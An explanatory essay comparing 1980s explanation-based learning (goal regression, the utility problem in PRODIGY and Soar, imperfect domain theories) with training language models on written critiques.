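# What explanation-based learning teaches about training AI models on written critiques

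## What was explanation-based learning, and what is a written critique?

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is an approach to machine learning that researchers developed mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s. An EBL program receives one example of a concept, uses rules and facts it already has to prove that the example belongs to the concept, and turns the proof into a general rule for later use. Work on EBL slowed after its researchers found that learned rules could make a program take longer to run, that the knowledge behind the proofs was often faulty, and that programs applied rules to cases the rules did not fit.

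Developers now train some language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, on written critiques. A critique is a short text about one piece of a model's work, and it usually gives a reason for its verdict. Like explanation-based learning, this method uses reasons attached to single cases. Whether it has the same problems is an open question.

### One example instead of many

Most machine learning relies on many examples, as it did in the 1980s. *Untutored Concept Learning* (DeJong, 1983) describes the usual method of the time, in which a teacher gives the program a series of inputs, each a list of features, and labels each one as an instance of a concept or not. The program then searches for the combination of features that distinguishes instances from non-instances.

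Any finite set of examples is consistent with a great many rules, so a method that generalizes from examples needs some further basis for choosing among them. This is usually a built-in preference, known as an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple descriptions. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) called these methods "similarity-based" and wrote that their basic difficulty is that they cannot justify the generalizations they produce.

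EBL uses knowledge in place of bias. If a program can prove why a single example belongs to a concept, the proof shows which features mattered. The proof also justifies the rule derived from it, but someone has to supply the knowledge first.

*Generalizations Based on Explanations* (DeJong, 1981) presented a program that could work out the general structure behind a situation from one instance of it. *Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) credited the revival of this approach to Silver, Mitchell and DeJong, who worked independently, and traced its roots to STRIPS, a 1972 robot planner that generalized its finished plans and kept them for reuse.

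### The four inputs

Mitchell and colleagues wanted one procedure to cover the various programs of the time. Their procedure takes four inputs, which they illustrated with a small problem about when it is safe to stack one object on another.

| Input | What it is | In the stacking problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | A definition of the concept to learn, in terms the program cannot yet test cheaply | x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y |
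| Training example | One instance of the concept, described by its features | A red box of volume 1 and density 0.1, resting on a blue end table |
| Domain theory | The rules and facts from which the program builds its explanation | Volume times density gives weight; the object of smaller weight is the lighter; an end table weighs 5 by default; 0.1 is less than 5 |
| Operationality criterion | The form that the learned rule must take | Only features used to describe examples, such as volume or colour, and a few easy tests such as "less than" |

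The operationality criterion is the least familiar of these. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that without it, the goal concept would already be a correct answer and there would be nothing to learn. "Safe if lighter" is true, but it is of little use to a program that has only volumes and densities. A learned rule therefore has to be both correct and easy to test. In another example, about learning when to apply a particular step in integral calculus, they noted that a rule with a hard-to-compute condition would make the problem solver worse.

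### From the proof to the rule

The program first explains the example by constructing a proof. The box is safe to stack on the table because it is lighter. It is lighter because it weighs 0.1, the table weighs 5, and 0.1 is less than 5. The box's weight is its volume times its density (1 times 0.1), and the table's weight is the default for end tables. Each branch of the proof now ends in something the operationality criterion allows, so the proof can stop.

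The description of the example also includes the objects' colours and their owners, Bonnie and Clyde. The proof uses neither, because the domain theory has no rule for inferring weight from colour or ownership, and only features that appear in the proof can appear in the learned rule. A similarity-based learner given the same single example would have no grounds for preferring density to colour, and would need more examples to choose between them.

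What remains still describes this one box, with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1. To find out which other values would serve, the program works backwards through the proof, a technique called goal regression. It starts from the goal for any two objects x and y. At each rule in the proof it replaces the conclusion with the conditions under which that rule would yield it:

```
SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)
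  if LIGHTER(x, y)
  if WEIGHT(x, w1) and WEIGHT(y, w2) and LESS(w1, w2)
  if VOLUME(x, v) and DENSITY(x, d) and LESS(v × d, 5)
     and ISA(y, ENDTABLE)
```

The last step replaces the first weight with the product v × d and the second with the default value of 5. The learned rule is that an object is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

The rule applies to lamps and books that the program has not encountered. Its threshold of 5 and the multiplication come from the domain theory, not from the description of the example. A similarity-based learner could in principle reach the same condition, but Mitchell and colleagues observed that it would first have to consider vast numbers of simpler and irrelevant ones. For instance, the data alone don't rule out that stacking is safe when the objects' owners are of different sexes.

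The backward pass is needed because replacing every particular name in the proof with a variable can produce the wrong generalization. *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer* (Mooney and Bennett, 1986) repeats an example from the STRIPS work in which a robot goes from one room to a second and pushes a box back into the first. If each room name becomes a variable, the general plan requires the box to end up in the room where the robot started, although nothing in the robot's actions requires this. The correct plan allows a third room. With a different set of actions, the same shortcut gives a plan that is too broad, because it drops a restriction that one of the actions has. How widely a lesson applies depends on the reasons behind it, and EBL had a mechanical way to work this out from those reasons.

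The learned rule is narrower than the goal concept. It doesn't cover desks, shelves, or sturdy objects that could bear any load, because the proof used only one of the ways stacking can be safe. Learning rules for the other ways would require other examples.

Everything in the learned rule already followed from the domain theory, so the program gains no knowledge that it did not already have implicitly. An obvious objection is that this should not be called learning. Mitchell and colleagues accepted the point but thought it misleading, because the rules of chess determine the best strategy in principle, yet a person who has just read them still has nearly everything to learn about playing. DeJong (1982), in *Automatic Schema Acquisition in a Natural Language Environment*, similarly held that learning adds nothing to what the program can represent but makes it more efficient, so it can do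 more with limited resources.

By the same reasoning, the example is unnecessary, since a program could rework the goal concept without one. Mitchell and colleagues answered by describing a program that learns to recognize cups by sight. Few of the countless possible cup designs exist, so without examples the program could work on designs it will never see. Examples direct it to the kinds that turn up.

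### Kidnapping, blackmail and an alternative view

DeJong came to explanation-based learning while trying to get computers to interpret stories. His programs relied on schemas, each containing knowledge about a familiar course of action such as theft or bargaining. Programmers had to write each schema by hand, and DeJong wanted the programs to learn new ones from what they read.

In the best-known example, a program processes a story about Mary, who wears blue jeans, and her rich father Fred. John forces Mary into his car at gunpoint and locks her in a hotel room. He then telephones Fred and demands $250,000, which Fred pays. The program has no schema for kidnapping, but it can interpret the events as a theft followed by a bargain. To make sense of the bargain, it needs a reason for Fred to pay, which it gets from the general knowledge that parents love their children. The program records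 such reasons as links between the events and the rules that justify them. It then generalizes the people, sums and actions as far as it can without breaking the links, and it drops the blue jeans because no link depends on them.

DeJong worked through a blackmail story in the same way. A bank teller finds that his boss has embezzled $100,000 and sends him a memo demanding $15,000 for silence. In the general schema, the $15,000 becomes any amount that the victim can raise and would rather pay than be exposed, and the memo becomes any form of communication. The schema does not require the victim to be the blackmailer's boss, because that detail plays no part in the explanation. DeJong did not want a schema from every story, so he set five tests for whether one was worth making, including whether the goal was common and whether the means were generally available. Plots from the television series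 *Mission: Impossible* would fail, because their bizarre methods always succeed but nobody would have reason to use them again.

One of DeJong and Mooney's six disagreements with the procedure of Mitchell and colleagues was that it generalizes too little. Suppose an ashtray weighs 1 by default and nobody has recorded its density. The ashtray is lighter than the end table, but the learned stacking rule cannot show this because it can only calculate weight from volume and density. The procedure would likewise turn the kidnapping story into a rule that requires a telephone, even though a ransom note would work as well. DeJong and Mooney proposed cutting the explanation off wherever the program already had a general schema for the job.

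They also doubted that anyone could write down the operationality criterion in advance. Whether a test takes little computation depends on the particular case as well as on the kind of test. For example, it is easy to decide whether 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, but in 1986 nobody could decide whether Fermat's last theorem was. They thought the criterion should follow from what the program can do at the time and loosen as the program learns.

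DeJong and Mooney's remarks on where explanations come from bear most directly on critiques. A program may construct an explanation alone or with help. A program that knew physics well would have to repeat something like Edison's invention of the light bulb to find out without help how to turn electricity into light. The hint "try tungsten" would make the search far shorter. Watching an expert also helps, because following someone else's solution is much easier than finding one. But DeJong and Mooney also noted that a hint steers the program towards one solution and away from others, such as neon lighting, and that an expert's wasteful habits can end up in the learned rule.

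### Language models and critiques

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It can write an answer, a piece of software or an instruction to another program by doing this repeatedly. Its behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. The context is the text available to the model while it works, including instructions, a user's question, documents and its own output so far. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next until someone trains the model again, but the context is lost after a conversation unless someone saves it and puts it back.

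Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text and then refine it. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* covers both methods, along with the training of reward models, which are separate models that supply the scores. Such a score is called a scalar reward, meaning a single number given without reasons.

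A critique is text that states what is right or wrong with a particular output, and usually why. The critic who writes it may be a person or another model. To see how a critique differs from other kinds of feedback, suppose a model handles refunds for an online shop. A customer gives an order number and writes that the goods arrived broken, and the model immediately issues a refund.

- A scalar reward might be 0.
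- A corrected action might be to ask for the email address on the order.
- A critique might read: "You paid the refund before checking who was asking. Order numbers are easy to guess, so the email address has to match first."

The zero doesn't show whether the mistake was the amount, the timing or the decision to refund at all. The corrected action shows a better choice for this customer. Only the critique gives a reason, and that reason also applies to cases the critique doesn't mention, such as a stranger asking to change a delivery address.

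Some texts that researchers call critiques contain no reasons. *Critique-GRPO (2025)*, a study of mathematical reasoning, used three kinds. The simplest is just a statement that the solution is incorrect, another adds the right answer, and the fullest is a step-by-step evaluation of the solution followed by a verdict. The likeness to EBL holds for the fullest kind but hardly at all for the other two. Critiques also have uses besides instruction. *EnGRICH (2026)* concerns reward models that write a critique with each judgment of which output is better, whereas a conventional reward model returns only a score.

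In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on critiques. The model attempted tasks such as changing a flight booking or shopping online, and a second model, the expert, reviewed every step. For each wrong step, the expert wrote a critique and a corrected action. The researchers kept the mistake in the context, added a fixed message that the step was wrong, and fine-tuned the first model to write the critique and then the corrected action. After training, the model works without a critic and isn't prompted to critique itself, so any benefit must come from how fine-tuning changed its weights.

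### How far the likeness goes

The parts of the two methods correspond fairly well. The mistaken refund is the training example, the critique is the explanation, and whatever the critic draws on is the domain theory. Operationality also has a counterpart, since a critique can rely on facts the model doesn't have. The expert in the work of Zeng and colleagues had access to reference actions and grading criteria that the trained model never sees. A critique that relied on these could be correct and still give the model nothing it could check while working.

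The differences are also large. An EBL explanation is a proof, and its rule is as sound as the domain theory behind it, whereas a critique is ordinary prose that may be mistaken or irrelevant even when it is fluent. EBL produces a separate rule that a researcher can read, time and delete. Fine-tuning on a critique instead makes a slight change spread over a great many weights. No backward pass through a proof determines which cases the lesson covers, so researchers can only find out by testing the model on new cases. (Some systems keep critiques as text and reread them, which is closer to a library of rules.) DeJong stressed that his method learned from successes and did not need a failure to trigger it, whereas critiques very often start from an error.

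The comparison is therefore an analogy. Both methods rely on reasons from single cases, but that does not show that they fail alike. EBL researchers measured what went wrong with their programs, and each failure they found suggests something specific to look for in models trained on critiques: a lesson that adds more work than it saves, a reason that is false, or a sound reason that the model applies in the wrong place.

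## Why did learned rules sometimes make programs slower?

A learned rule saves time only when it applies, but a program also has to test it in many situations where it doesn't. The work of testing a rule is called its match cost. If testing the rules takes more time than they save, the program runs slower than it did before learning, even when every rule is correct. EBL researchers called this the utility problem. Holder's *Unifying Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning by Modeling the Utility of Learned Knowledge* traces the term to Steven Minton. In 1985 Minton found that the performance of a program called Morris eventually fell as it stored more macro-operators, which are sequences of actions that can be reused as a single step. He then tackled the problem in PRODIGY, a planning program.

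### What a rule has to save

These programs solved problems by search. At each step they chose among several possible actions, and a wrong choice could lead to a long dead end. Francis and Ram write in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* that a program without guidance examines about b^d states, where b is the number of choices at each step and d is the number of steps in the solution. With three choices and ten steps, that is 59,049 states. Control rules reduce the number by recommending some choices and ruling out others. EBL can derive such rules from a program's own past searches.

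The program has to test its control rules at every state it visits, however. Francis and Ram worked out when this makes learning a net loss. In simplified notation, the program becomes slower if

```
(C − C′) × A  <  C′ × R
```

where C is the number of states it examines without rules and C′ the number with them. A is the cost of looking up the available actions at one state, and R is the cost of testing the control rules there. Suppose the rules cut the search from 1,000 states to 100, and looking up actions costs 1 unit. The rules save 900 units, so the program loses time if testing them costs more than 9 units per state.

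Learned rules can save only a limited amount of time, because the program must still work through the steps of the solution itself. But if the program checks rules one after another and keeps adding more, the time spent testing them can grow without limit. Francis and Ram found that case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves a similar past problem and adapts its solution, is more resistant to this slowdown. A case-based program searches its library once per problem instead of once per step, so each search can take much longer before the program becomes slower overall.

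Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, had already set the standard that the cumulative benefits of control knowledge must exceed the cumulative cost of testing it. Minton's formula applies this standard to a single rule. A University of Minnesota Duluth lecture on EBL gives it as:

```
utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost
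```

The average saving is the time the program saves when it uses the rule. The application frequency is the probability that the rule applies when the program tests it. The average match cost is the time a test takes, whether or not the rule applies.

For example, a rule that saves 50 milliseconds but applies in only one test out of 20 saves an average of 2.5 milliseconds per test. If each test takes 3 milliseconds, the rule's utility is −0.5 milliseconds per test, so it slows the program down. Rewriting the rule so that each test takes 1 millisecond would make it worth keeping. According to the lecture, rules that almost match waste more time than obviously irrelevant ones.

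Minton's formula also replaced the older operationality criterion. He objected that a rule can meet that criterion and still slow the program down. A rule's utility depends on which problems the program is later given, so nobody can determine it from the rule alone.

### How PRODIGY learned and forgot

PRODIGY solved problems such as rearranging blocks by looking for actions that would bring the current state closer to the goal. It repeatedly chose which state to explore, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to use it on. A control rule could select, reject or prefer an option in any of these choices. PRODIGY's domain theory covered its own decision-making as well as the blocks, so it could explain why one of its choices had failed.

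Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* describes how the program PRODIGY learned. After working on a problem, PRODIGY went through the record of its search and picked out choices worth explaining. These were choices that had succeeded, had failed, had undone something already achieved, or had been the only option that did not fail. PRODIGY explained each one and turned the explanation into a rule.

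These first versions were wordy and slow to test, so the program next simplified their conditions, using both general methods and facts about the domain that a person had supplied. Zito-Wolf complained that the book did not measure how much PRODIGY depended on these facts. In *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Minton, 1991), Minton pointed to a test in the blocks domain. Without the facts, performance after learning was about 30% worse, though still significantly better than with no learning.

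PRODIGY then tracked each rule as it was used. It added up the time spent testing the rule and the estimated time saved whenever the rule applied. If the total testing time exceeded the total estimated time saved, PRODIGY discarded the rule. It typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

Minton tested PRODIGY in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. In each, PRODIGY learned from a set of training problems, went through a settling phase in which it only evaluated its rules, and was then tested on randomly generated problems of increasing difficulty. It solved them two to three times as fast as it did without learning, close to its speed with hand-written rules. In two of the three domains, it also beat a version that stored macro-operators. Both compression and the discarding of rules were critical to these results.

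A factor of two or three may seem small when search time grows exponentially. Minton attributed the small factor to a time limit. He stopped the program if it took too long on a problem, and without learned rules it often reached the limit on the larger problems. The measured times therefore understate how long unguided search would have taken. On the other hand, the training set favoured PRODIGY. Minton had arranged the training problems from easy to hard because the program learned its best rules from simple ones. Complicated examples tended to give rules too specific to be of much use.

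Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from actions that interfered with one another, not from successes. Minton said his results did not warrant concluding that failures are better to learn from, which matters here because critiques also often start from an error. Zito-Wolf noted that PRODIGY selected examples of success more restrictively than examples of failure. He also noted that the book did not report how many rules of each kind the program had generated before discarding most of them, so it is unclear whether successes led to worse rules or just to fewer.

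### A few expensive rules

Many rules that are each quick to check can slow a program down, but so can a few that are slow to check. Researchers found this with Soar, a system intended to have general intelligence. When Soar can't determine how to proceed, it sets up a subproblem. Once it has solved the subproblem, it creates a rule, called a chunk, whose conditions are the facts that the solution depended on. In later situations that meet these conditions, the chunk supplies the result directly. Chunking is a form of EBL, but Soar, unlike PRODIGY, kept every rule it learned.

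Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect of chunking on eight tasks. They separated the number of actions from the time per action, most of which is spent testing rules.

| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action (approx.) | Overall speedup | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
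| Eight-puzzle | 6.53-fold | 6.7-fold | 0.99 | 11 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21-fold | 17-fold | 0.32 | 3 |
| Grid | 13.54-fold | 17-fold | 0.85 | 14 |
| Magic-square | 6.59-fold | 25-fold | 0.25 | 5 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59-fold | 1.1-fold | 10.27 | 10 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20-fold | 1.2-fold | 5.16 | 4 |
| Water jug | 9.13-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.22 | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.09-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.04 | 14 |

In Magic-square, learning cut the number of actions Soar needed by a factor of 6.59, but each action took about 25 times as long, so the run took four times as long as before. Five chunks (learned rules) were enough to cause this slowdown. Measured only by the number of actions, learning was a large success in all eight tasks.

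The slowdowns were rare. Tambe and colleagues had several dozen Soar tasks and found expensive chunks in only four, those in the upper half of the table. They considered the table's other four tasks typical of the rest. But they wanted a system that could run without supervision, so they couldn't rely on a person to notice when learning had made it four times slower.

### Why one rule can take so long to test

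The Grid task shows where the time goes. The program has to travel from point A to point B on a grid, by a route four steps long. Each point has four neighbours. The program considers the four possible moves at each step, picks one using some guidance, and goes on. After solving the problem once, it learns a rule that amounts to this:

```
if   the current position is x
and  x is connected to y
and  y is connected to z
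and  z is connected to w
and  w is connected to d
and  d is the destination
then prefer the move from x to y
```

The rule is correct and general, since it works for any two points four steps apart. To test it, the program has to find points that fit y, z, w and d. There are 4 candidates for y, and each has 4 neighbours that could be z, which makes 16 partial routes. Extending these gives 64 routes of three steps and 256 of four. The program therefore generates 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches for one decision. Before learning, it generated 4 per step and 16 for the whole journey.

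The number of partial matches grows exponentially with the length of the route. On an unlimited grid it is (4^(p+1) − 4)/3 for a route of p steps, so a six-step rule would need 5,460. Much of this work is useless, because the 256 four-step routes end at only 25 different points and the program needs just one route to one of them.

A learned rule moves Soar's search into the matcher, the part of the program that tests rules. The original search could use knowledge to choose a promising direction, but the matcher can't, and it looks for every possible way to satisfy the rule's conditions. Tambe and colleagues noted that matching such rules is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method can avoid exponential growth in matching time in every case.

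The length of the rules was a lesser cause. Chunks that were slow to match had 23.2 conditions on average, and those that were quick to match had 18.2. The order in which the matcher checked the conditions made more difference. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program to find the best order, which cut the time per action by a factor of two to three in the four slow tasks. But the program could take up to an hour to order a single rule, and exponential growth was still possible even with the best order.

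### Testing rules before trusting them

Researchers tried several remedies, and each had drawbacks. PRODIGY measured rules in use and discarded those that took too much time. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) criticized two of the shortcuts it took. PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving from a single example, which might not be representative. It also ignored how rules affect each other. For instance, if two rules steer the program away from the same dead end, the second takes time to match but saves almost none. Gratch and DeJong reported that these shortcuts could make PRODIGY as much as ten times slower than it had been without learning.

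Their own system, COMPOSER, put new rules on probation. It tested a candidate rule's conditions during training but did not act on the result. After solving each problem, it worked out which parts of the search the rule would have avoided, and subtracted the match cost from the time this would have saved. It repeated this over many problems until it was confident that the rule helped or hurt:

```
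V² / X²  <  n / a²
```

Here X is the rule's average utility over n problems, V² is the variance of its utility, and a is a constant that depends on the required confidence, which Gratch and DeJong set at 90%. The larger and steadier a rule's effect, the fewer problems it needs to pass this test. COMPOSER then adopted the best of the helpful rules and discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates, because the new rule might have changed their value.

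COMPOSER got better results than the rival methods in three domains after the same 100 training problems. In one of the three it adopted no rules, apparently because none of the candidates would have helped. Its training was slower, however, because the program had to test candidate rules without benefiting from them.

PALO, a method that Greiner and Jurisica applied to EBL in 1992, gave a stronger guarantee than COMPOSER but needed more training problems. It kept the probability of error below a set limit, which COMPOSER did only approximately. Gratch and DeJong found that their version of PALO adopted no rules within 100 training problems, so they let it continue until it adopted its first rule or reached 10,000 problems. In one domain it eventually did better than COMPOSER. Subramanian and Hunter also used statistics in *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms*.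 They estimated, within error bounds chosen by the user, how much computation a whole set of problems would take.

A much simpler approach is to keep every rule but stop learning early. Holder and Chaudhry tried this in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, using a small language parser and an artificial set of rules about family relationships. The work needed to solve test problems was lowest after four training problems for the parser and three for the family rules, then rose. They could not predict the best stopping point, so they had to find it by testing the rules on a separate set of problems.

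### Making the rules cheaper

Filtering did not suit Soar because, by design, the system could not inspect its own rules and so could not reason about their costs. Its designers also didn't want to build in a fixed mechanism that it could not override. Tambe and colleagues gave the example of a time limit on matching, which might cut off a rule that controls an important external device just when the device has to respond.

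They instead restricted what a rule could express. In the original Grid task, a point is "connected" to four others. The restricted version labels these neighbours separately as above, below, left and right. The program then learns a rule for a particular route, such as up, right, up, right. Each step has only one candidate, so testing the rule takes 4 partial matches instead of 340.

The restriction makes the rules less general. A rule for up, right, up, right doesn't help with a destination four steps to the left. The program needs 25 rules to cover everything the single general rule covered. Testing all of them takes 100 partial matches, which is still less than a third of the original number.

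In the experiments, the restricted versions were faster after learning in all four slow tasks. Learning had slowed Magic-square from 13.9 seconds to 18.7, but it sped up the restricted version from 12.6 seconds to 2.7 with the same number of chunks. The Eight-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, went from 26.7 seconds to 8.9, but Soar had to learn 86 chunks instead of 11. Tambe and colleagues picked the extra training problems by hand so that each would teach something new, and a program that took problems as they came would probably need more.

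Replacing one general rule with many specific ones can also fail to save any work. If the task is to get from the root of a branching tree to any of its tips, each tip needs its own rule, and together these rules take as much computation to test as the general one. Tambe and colleagues still preferred the specific rules, because each new route adds only a little computation, whereas the general rule can add all of it at once. In many domains, the program also encounters only a small part of the tree.

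In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom called a rule expensive if using it takes more computation than the problem solving it came from. They found that this could happen because the learning procedure, in summarizing that problem solving as a rule, left out information the program had used to keep its search short.

The most surprising omission was the program's earlier control rules. For example, a program crossing a grid might have a rule that makes it try the point to its right first. EBL systems deliberately leave such rules out of the explanation because they affect only how quickly the program finds an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Leaving them out makes the learned rule more general, but the matcher then has to search in every direction when the original program looked in only one.

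The other two losses are more technical. Soar merged equivalent results during problem solving and processed them once, but the matcher processed each one separately. The learned rule also flattened the linked steps of the original work into a single list of conditions.

Kim and Rosenbloom changed the procedure to preserve all three kinds of information. They proved that using a rule would then never take more work than the problem solving it replaced. The new rules are somewhat more specialized than ordinary ones, but less so than those of Tambe and colleagues, and the procedure doesn't limit how a programmer may describe a task. The proof doesn't guarantee that a rule will save time overall. By Minton's formula, a rule that seldom applies can still lose time, even if the work of matching it is bounded.

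None of this addresses the slowdown that comes from having a great many rules. Robert Doorenbos worked on that problem in 1993 and 1994 by improving the matcher. His version shared work between rules with common conditions and avoided work on rules that were irrelevant to the situation. According to Kim and Rosenbloom, a system using it could learn more than a million rules while matching time grew more slowly than the number of rules. Individual rules could still be slow to match, so Kim and Rosenbloom concentrated on that problem.

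### When explanations help

All these remedies start from a given explanation and try to limit how much the resulting rule slows the program. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, instead asked which explanations lead to useful rules. He concluded that PRODIGY depended on finding explanations that are not recursive. An explanation is recursive if proving a statement about one thing involves proving the same kind of statement about another.

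Suppose a robot has to clear block A, which has block B on top of it and block C on top of B. To explain how the robot cleared A, the program has to explain how it cleared B, which takes an explanation of the same form. A rule based on the whole explanation describes a stack of three, so the program would need another rule for a stack of four, and so on. A failure often has a shorter explanation. Minton's example of a useful rule learned from failure was "Don't try to stack a block on itself". Trying to do so fails for the same reason however many blocks there are.

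This may explain why PRODIGY learned more from its failures. In Minton's domains, explanations of success tended to be recursive, unlike explanations of failure. If so, the advantage came from the structure of the explanations in those domains and could disappear in others.

Etzioni's theory also implied that PRODIGY might not need examples. He wrote STATIC, a program that looked for non-recursive explanations using only the definition of the domain. STATIC matched PRODIGY's performance in each of Minton's three domains. Mitchell and colleagues had valued examples because they direct a program to realistic cases, but this gave PRODIGY no advantage in these domains.

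Gratch and DeJong later tested how much of this success was due to the absence of recursion. They changed PRODIGY so that it kept only rules with non-recursive explanations. In all three of their domains, this version did worse than the methods they compared it with. The best rules were non-recursive, but so were many harmful ones, and a single non-recursive rule caused most of the slowdown in one domain. The result shows that a program can't identify a useful rule from the form of its explanation alone. It doesn't fully test STATIC, which generates its rules differently and which Etzioni had found to be faster than PRODIGY in one of the same domains.

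### The same curve in other kinds of learning

Holder argued that the utility problem also affects learning methods other than EBL. He plotted the performance of several learning programs against the amount they had learned, and each program's performance rose to a peak and then declined.

One of the programs built decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests on their features. As the program added tests, its accuracy on new examples rose and then fell, ending at 88% to 98% of its peak, depending on the data. The accuracy of small neural networks also rose and then fell over 1,000 rounds of training, ending at 83% to 93% of its peak. Published results for programs that learn sets of classification rules also showed a decline.

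Holder's example of explanation-based learning was a simple planner that stored generalized plans. By the end, its speed had fallen to 67% of its peak in a blocks domain and 76% in a robot domain. These percentages are somewhat arbitrary because, as Holder acknowledged, they would have been lower if the planner had stored more plans.

He proposed fitting a parabola to the results of earlier runs and stopping a program's learning at the curve's peak. For the classification programs, this brought accuracy close to the true peak. People can use the method without knowing why performance declines, which makes it widely applicable but also limits what the common pattern can explain.

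The decline in the classification programs comes from overfitting, in which a program picks up accidental patterns in its training examples and makes mistakes on new ones. Holder and Chaudhry saw a similar cause in EBL, because rules that suit the training problems may not suit later ones. But an EBL rule that no longer helps can still be correct and only waste time. A neural network of fixed size takes as long to produce an answer after 1,000 rounds of training as after one, so more training can reduce its accuracy but not its speed. Fine-tuning a language model on critiques can likewise reduce its accuracy, but it doesn't increase the calculation the model does per word, whereas advice kept as text gives the model more to read.

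## What happened when the theory behind the explanations was flawed?

EBL derives its rules from a domain theory, so a false statement in the theory can make a learned rule wrong, even if the rule is quick to test. A missing statement can stop the program from learning at all. Zito-Wolf noted that EBL needs a complete and correct theory to support its explanations. He called this requirement untenable in the many domains where there is no limit to what might be relevant and events are uncertain.

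Mitchell and colleagues had recognized the problem in 1986. They thought that chess and circuit design had sufficient theories, but that it was unrealistic to expect one for most real-world tasks. They classified imperfect theories as incomplete, intractable or inconsistent.

### Gaps, endless proofs and contradictions

An incomplete theory lacks some of the knowledge needed for a proof. Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of a stock whose price doubled over twelve months. Economics can't prove why it doubled, so a program has no proof to generalize. But even a weak theory can suggest which facts matter. The company's cash in hand may have something to do with the rise, but its president's middle initial probably doesn't.

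An intractable theory contains enough knowledge for a proof, but finding the proof would take too much computation. The rules of chess determine whether White can force at least a draw after opening with the king's pawn moved two squares, yet no program could work through enough games to prove the answer. People reason with approximations instead, for example that a king is safe when many friendly pieces surround it. This is usually true, except in cases like a smothered mate, where a knight checkmates a king whose own pieces block its escape.

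An inconsistent theory supports contradictory conclusions. The stacking theory, for example, gives end tables a default weight of 5 but can also calculate their weight from volume and density. If an end table has a volume of 2 and a density of 1, the program can prove both that it weighs 5 and that it weighs 2.

A theory can avoid all three faults and still be incorrect. Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, made wrong knowledge a category of its own. They also argued that the original classes overlap. Approximations that make a theory tractable can leave gaps or contradictions in it, and a contradiction may arise only because the theory lacks a fact that would rule out one side. They therefore listed the difficulties a program would run into and the flaw behind each one:

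| What the program encounters | Likely flaw in the theory |
|---|---|
| A gap in the explanation | A rule or fact is missing |
| Explanations of two contradictory conclusions | A rule or fact is wrong, or the theory lacks one that would defeat one of the explanations |
| Several explanations when only one can be true | The theory lacks the detail to tell them apart |
| Too many paths to search | The theory lacks the detail to choose among them |
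| Too many small steps to finish | The theory is intractable |

Rajamoney and DeJong wanted the program to repair its theory by designing experiments. In their example, someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second, colder container. The program's theory covers boiling, the flow of vapour and condensation, but not which liquid boils first. The program therefore finds three explanations, in which the liquid is alcohol, water or a mixture of the two. Only the first would make the example worth learning from, as a way to separate alcohol from water. An experiment to identify the liquid shows which explanation is correct.

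Under this approach, the program changes nothing until it detects a problem. A false statement that causes no gap, contradiction or delay can stay in the theory and shape every rule that depends on it.

### A valid proof of a false conclusion

The learned stacking rule allows an object to be placed on an end table if the object's volume times its density is less than 5. Suppose a fragile end table really weighs 2 and someone wants to put a box weighing 3 on it. The original definition counts this as safe only if the table is not fragile or the box is lighter than the table. Neither is true, but the program still classifies the box as safe to stack because 3 is less than 5.

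The deduction is valid, but the premise that the table weighs 5 is flawed. That weight was only a default, meant for cases where the program had no better information, and EBL turned it into a fixed number. The rule checks the volume and density of the box but not those of the table, so it gives the same answer even if the table's true weight is easy to work out. Before learning, the program could at least have derived both weights and found the contradiction, but the learned rule skips that reasoning.

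This is overgeneralization, because the rule covers cases that don't belong to the concept. The training example didn't expose the error because the original box weighed 0.1, which is less than both 5 and 2. The program was right that the box was safe but wrong about why. A critique can also reach a correct verdict for a false reason, and the mistake shows up only in a new case where the true and false reasons lead to different answers.

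A program can also overgeneralize because it has explanations for particular cases but no general theory. Mitchell and colleagues discussed ANALOGY, a program that Winston and others had built to recognize cups. Its knowledge consisted of examples with notes about causes, such as a brick that is stable because it has a flat bottom. ANALOGY used the brick to explain why a flat-bottomed cup is stable. It then generalized as if everything with a flat bottom were stable, though a tall, top-heavy vase is not. Mitchell and colleagues considered the explanation plausible but found no valid basis for the generalization.

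### Conditions that Soar left out

Soar could overgeneralize even when its domain theory was correct. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) summarizes a 1986 analysis of the problem by Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell. Chunking, Soar's learning method, works if the result of a subproblem depends only on the rules that Soar used, but sometimes the result also depends on there being nothing left to do.

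Their example was finding the highest number in a set. The program compares each number with the highest so far and stops when none remain. Suppose the numbers are 3, 8 and 5. The program finds that 8 is greater than 3 and 5, and these facts can go into the chunk. The answer also depends on there being no fourth number, but the chunk leaves that out. If the program later receives 3, 8, 5 and 12, the chunk can apply as soon as it finds three numbers that fit, and wrongly give 8 as the highest.

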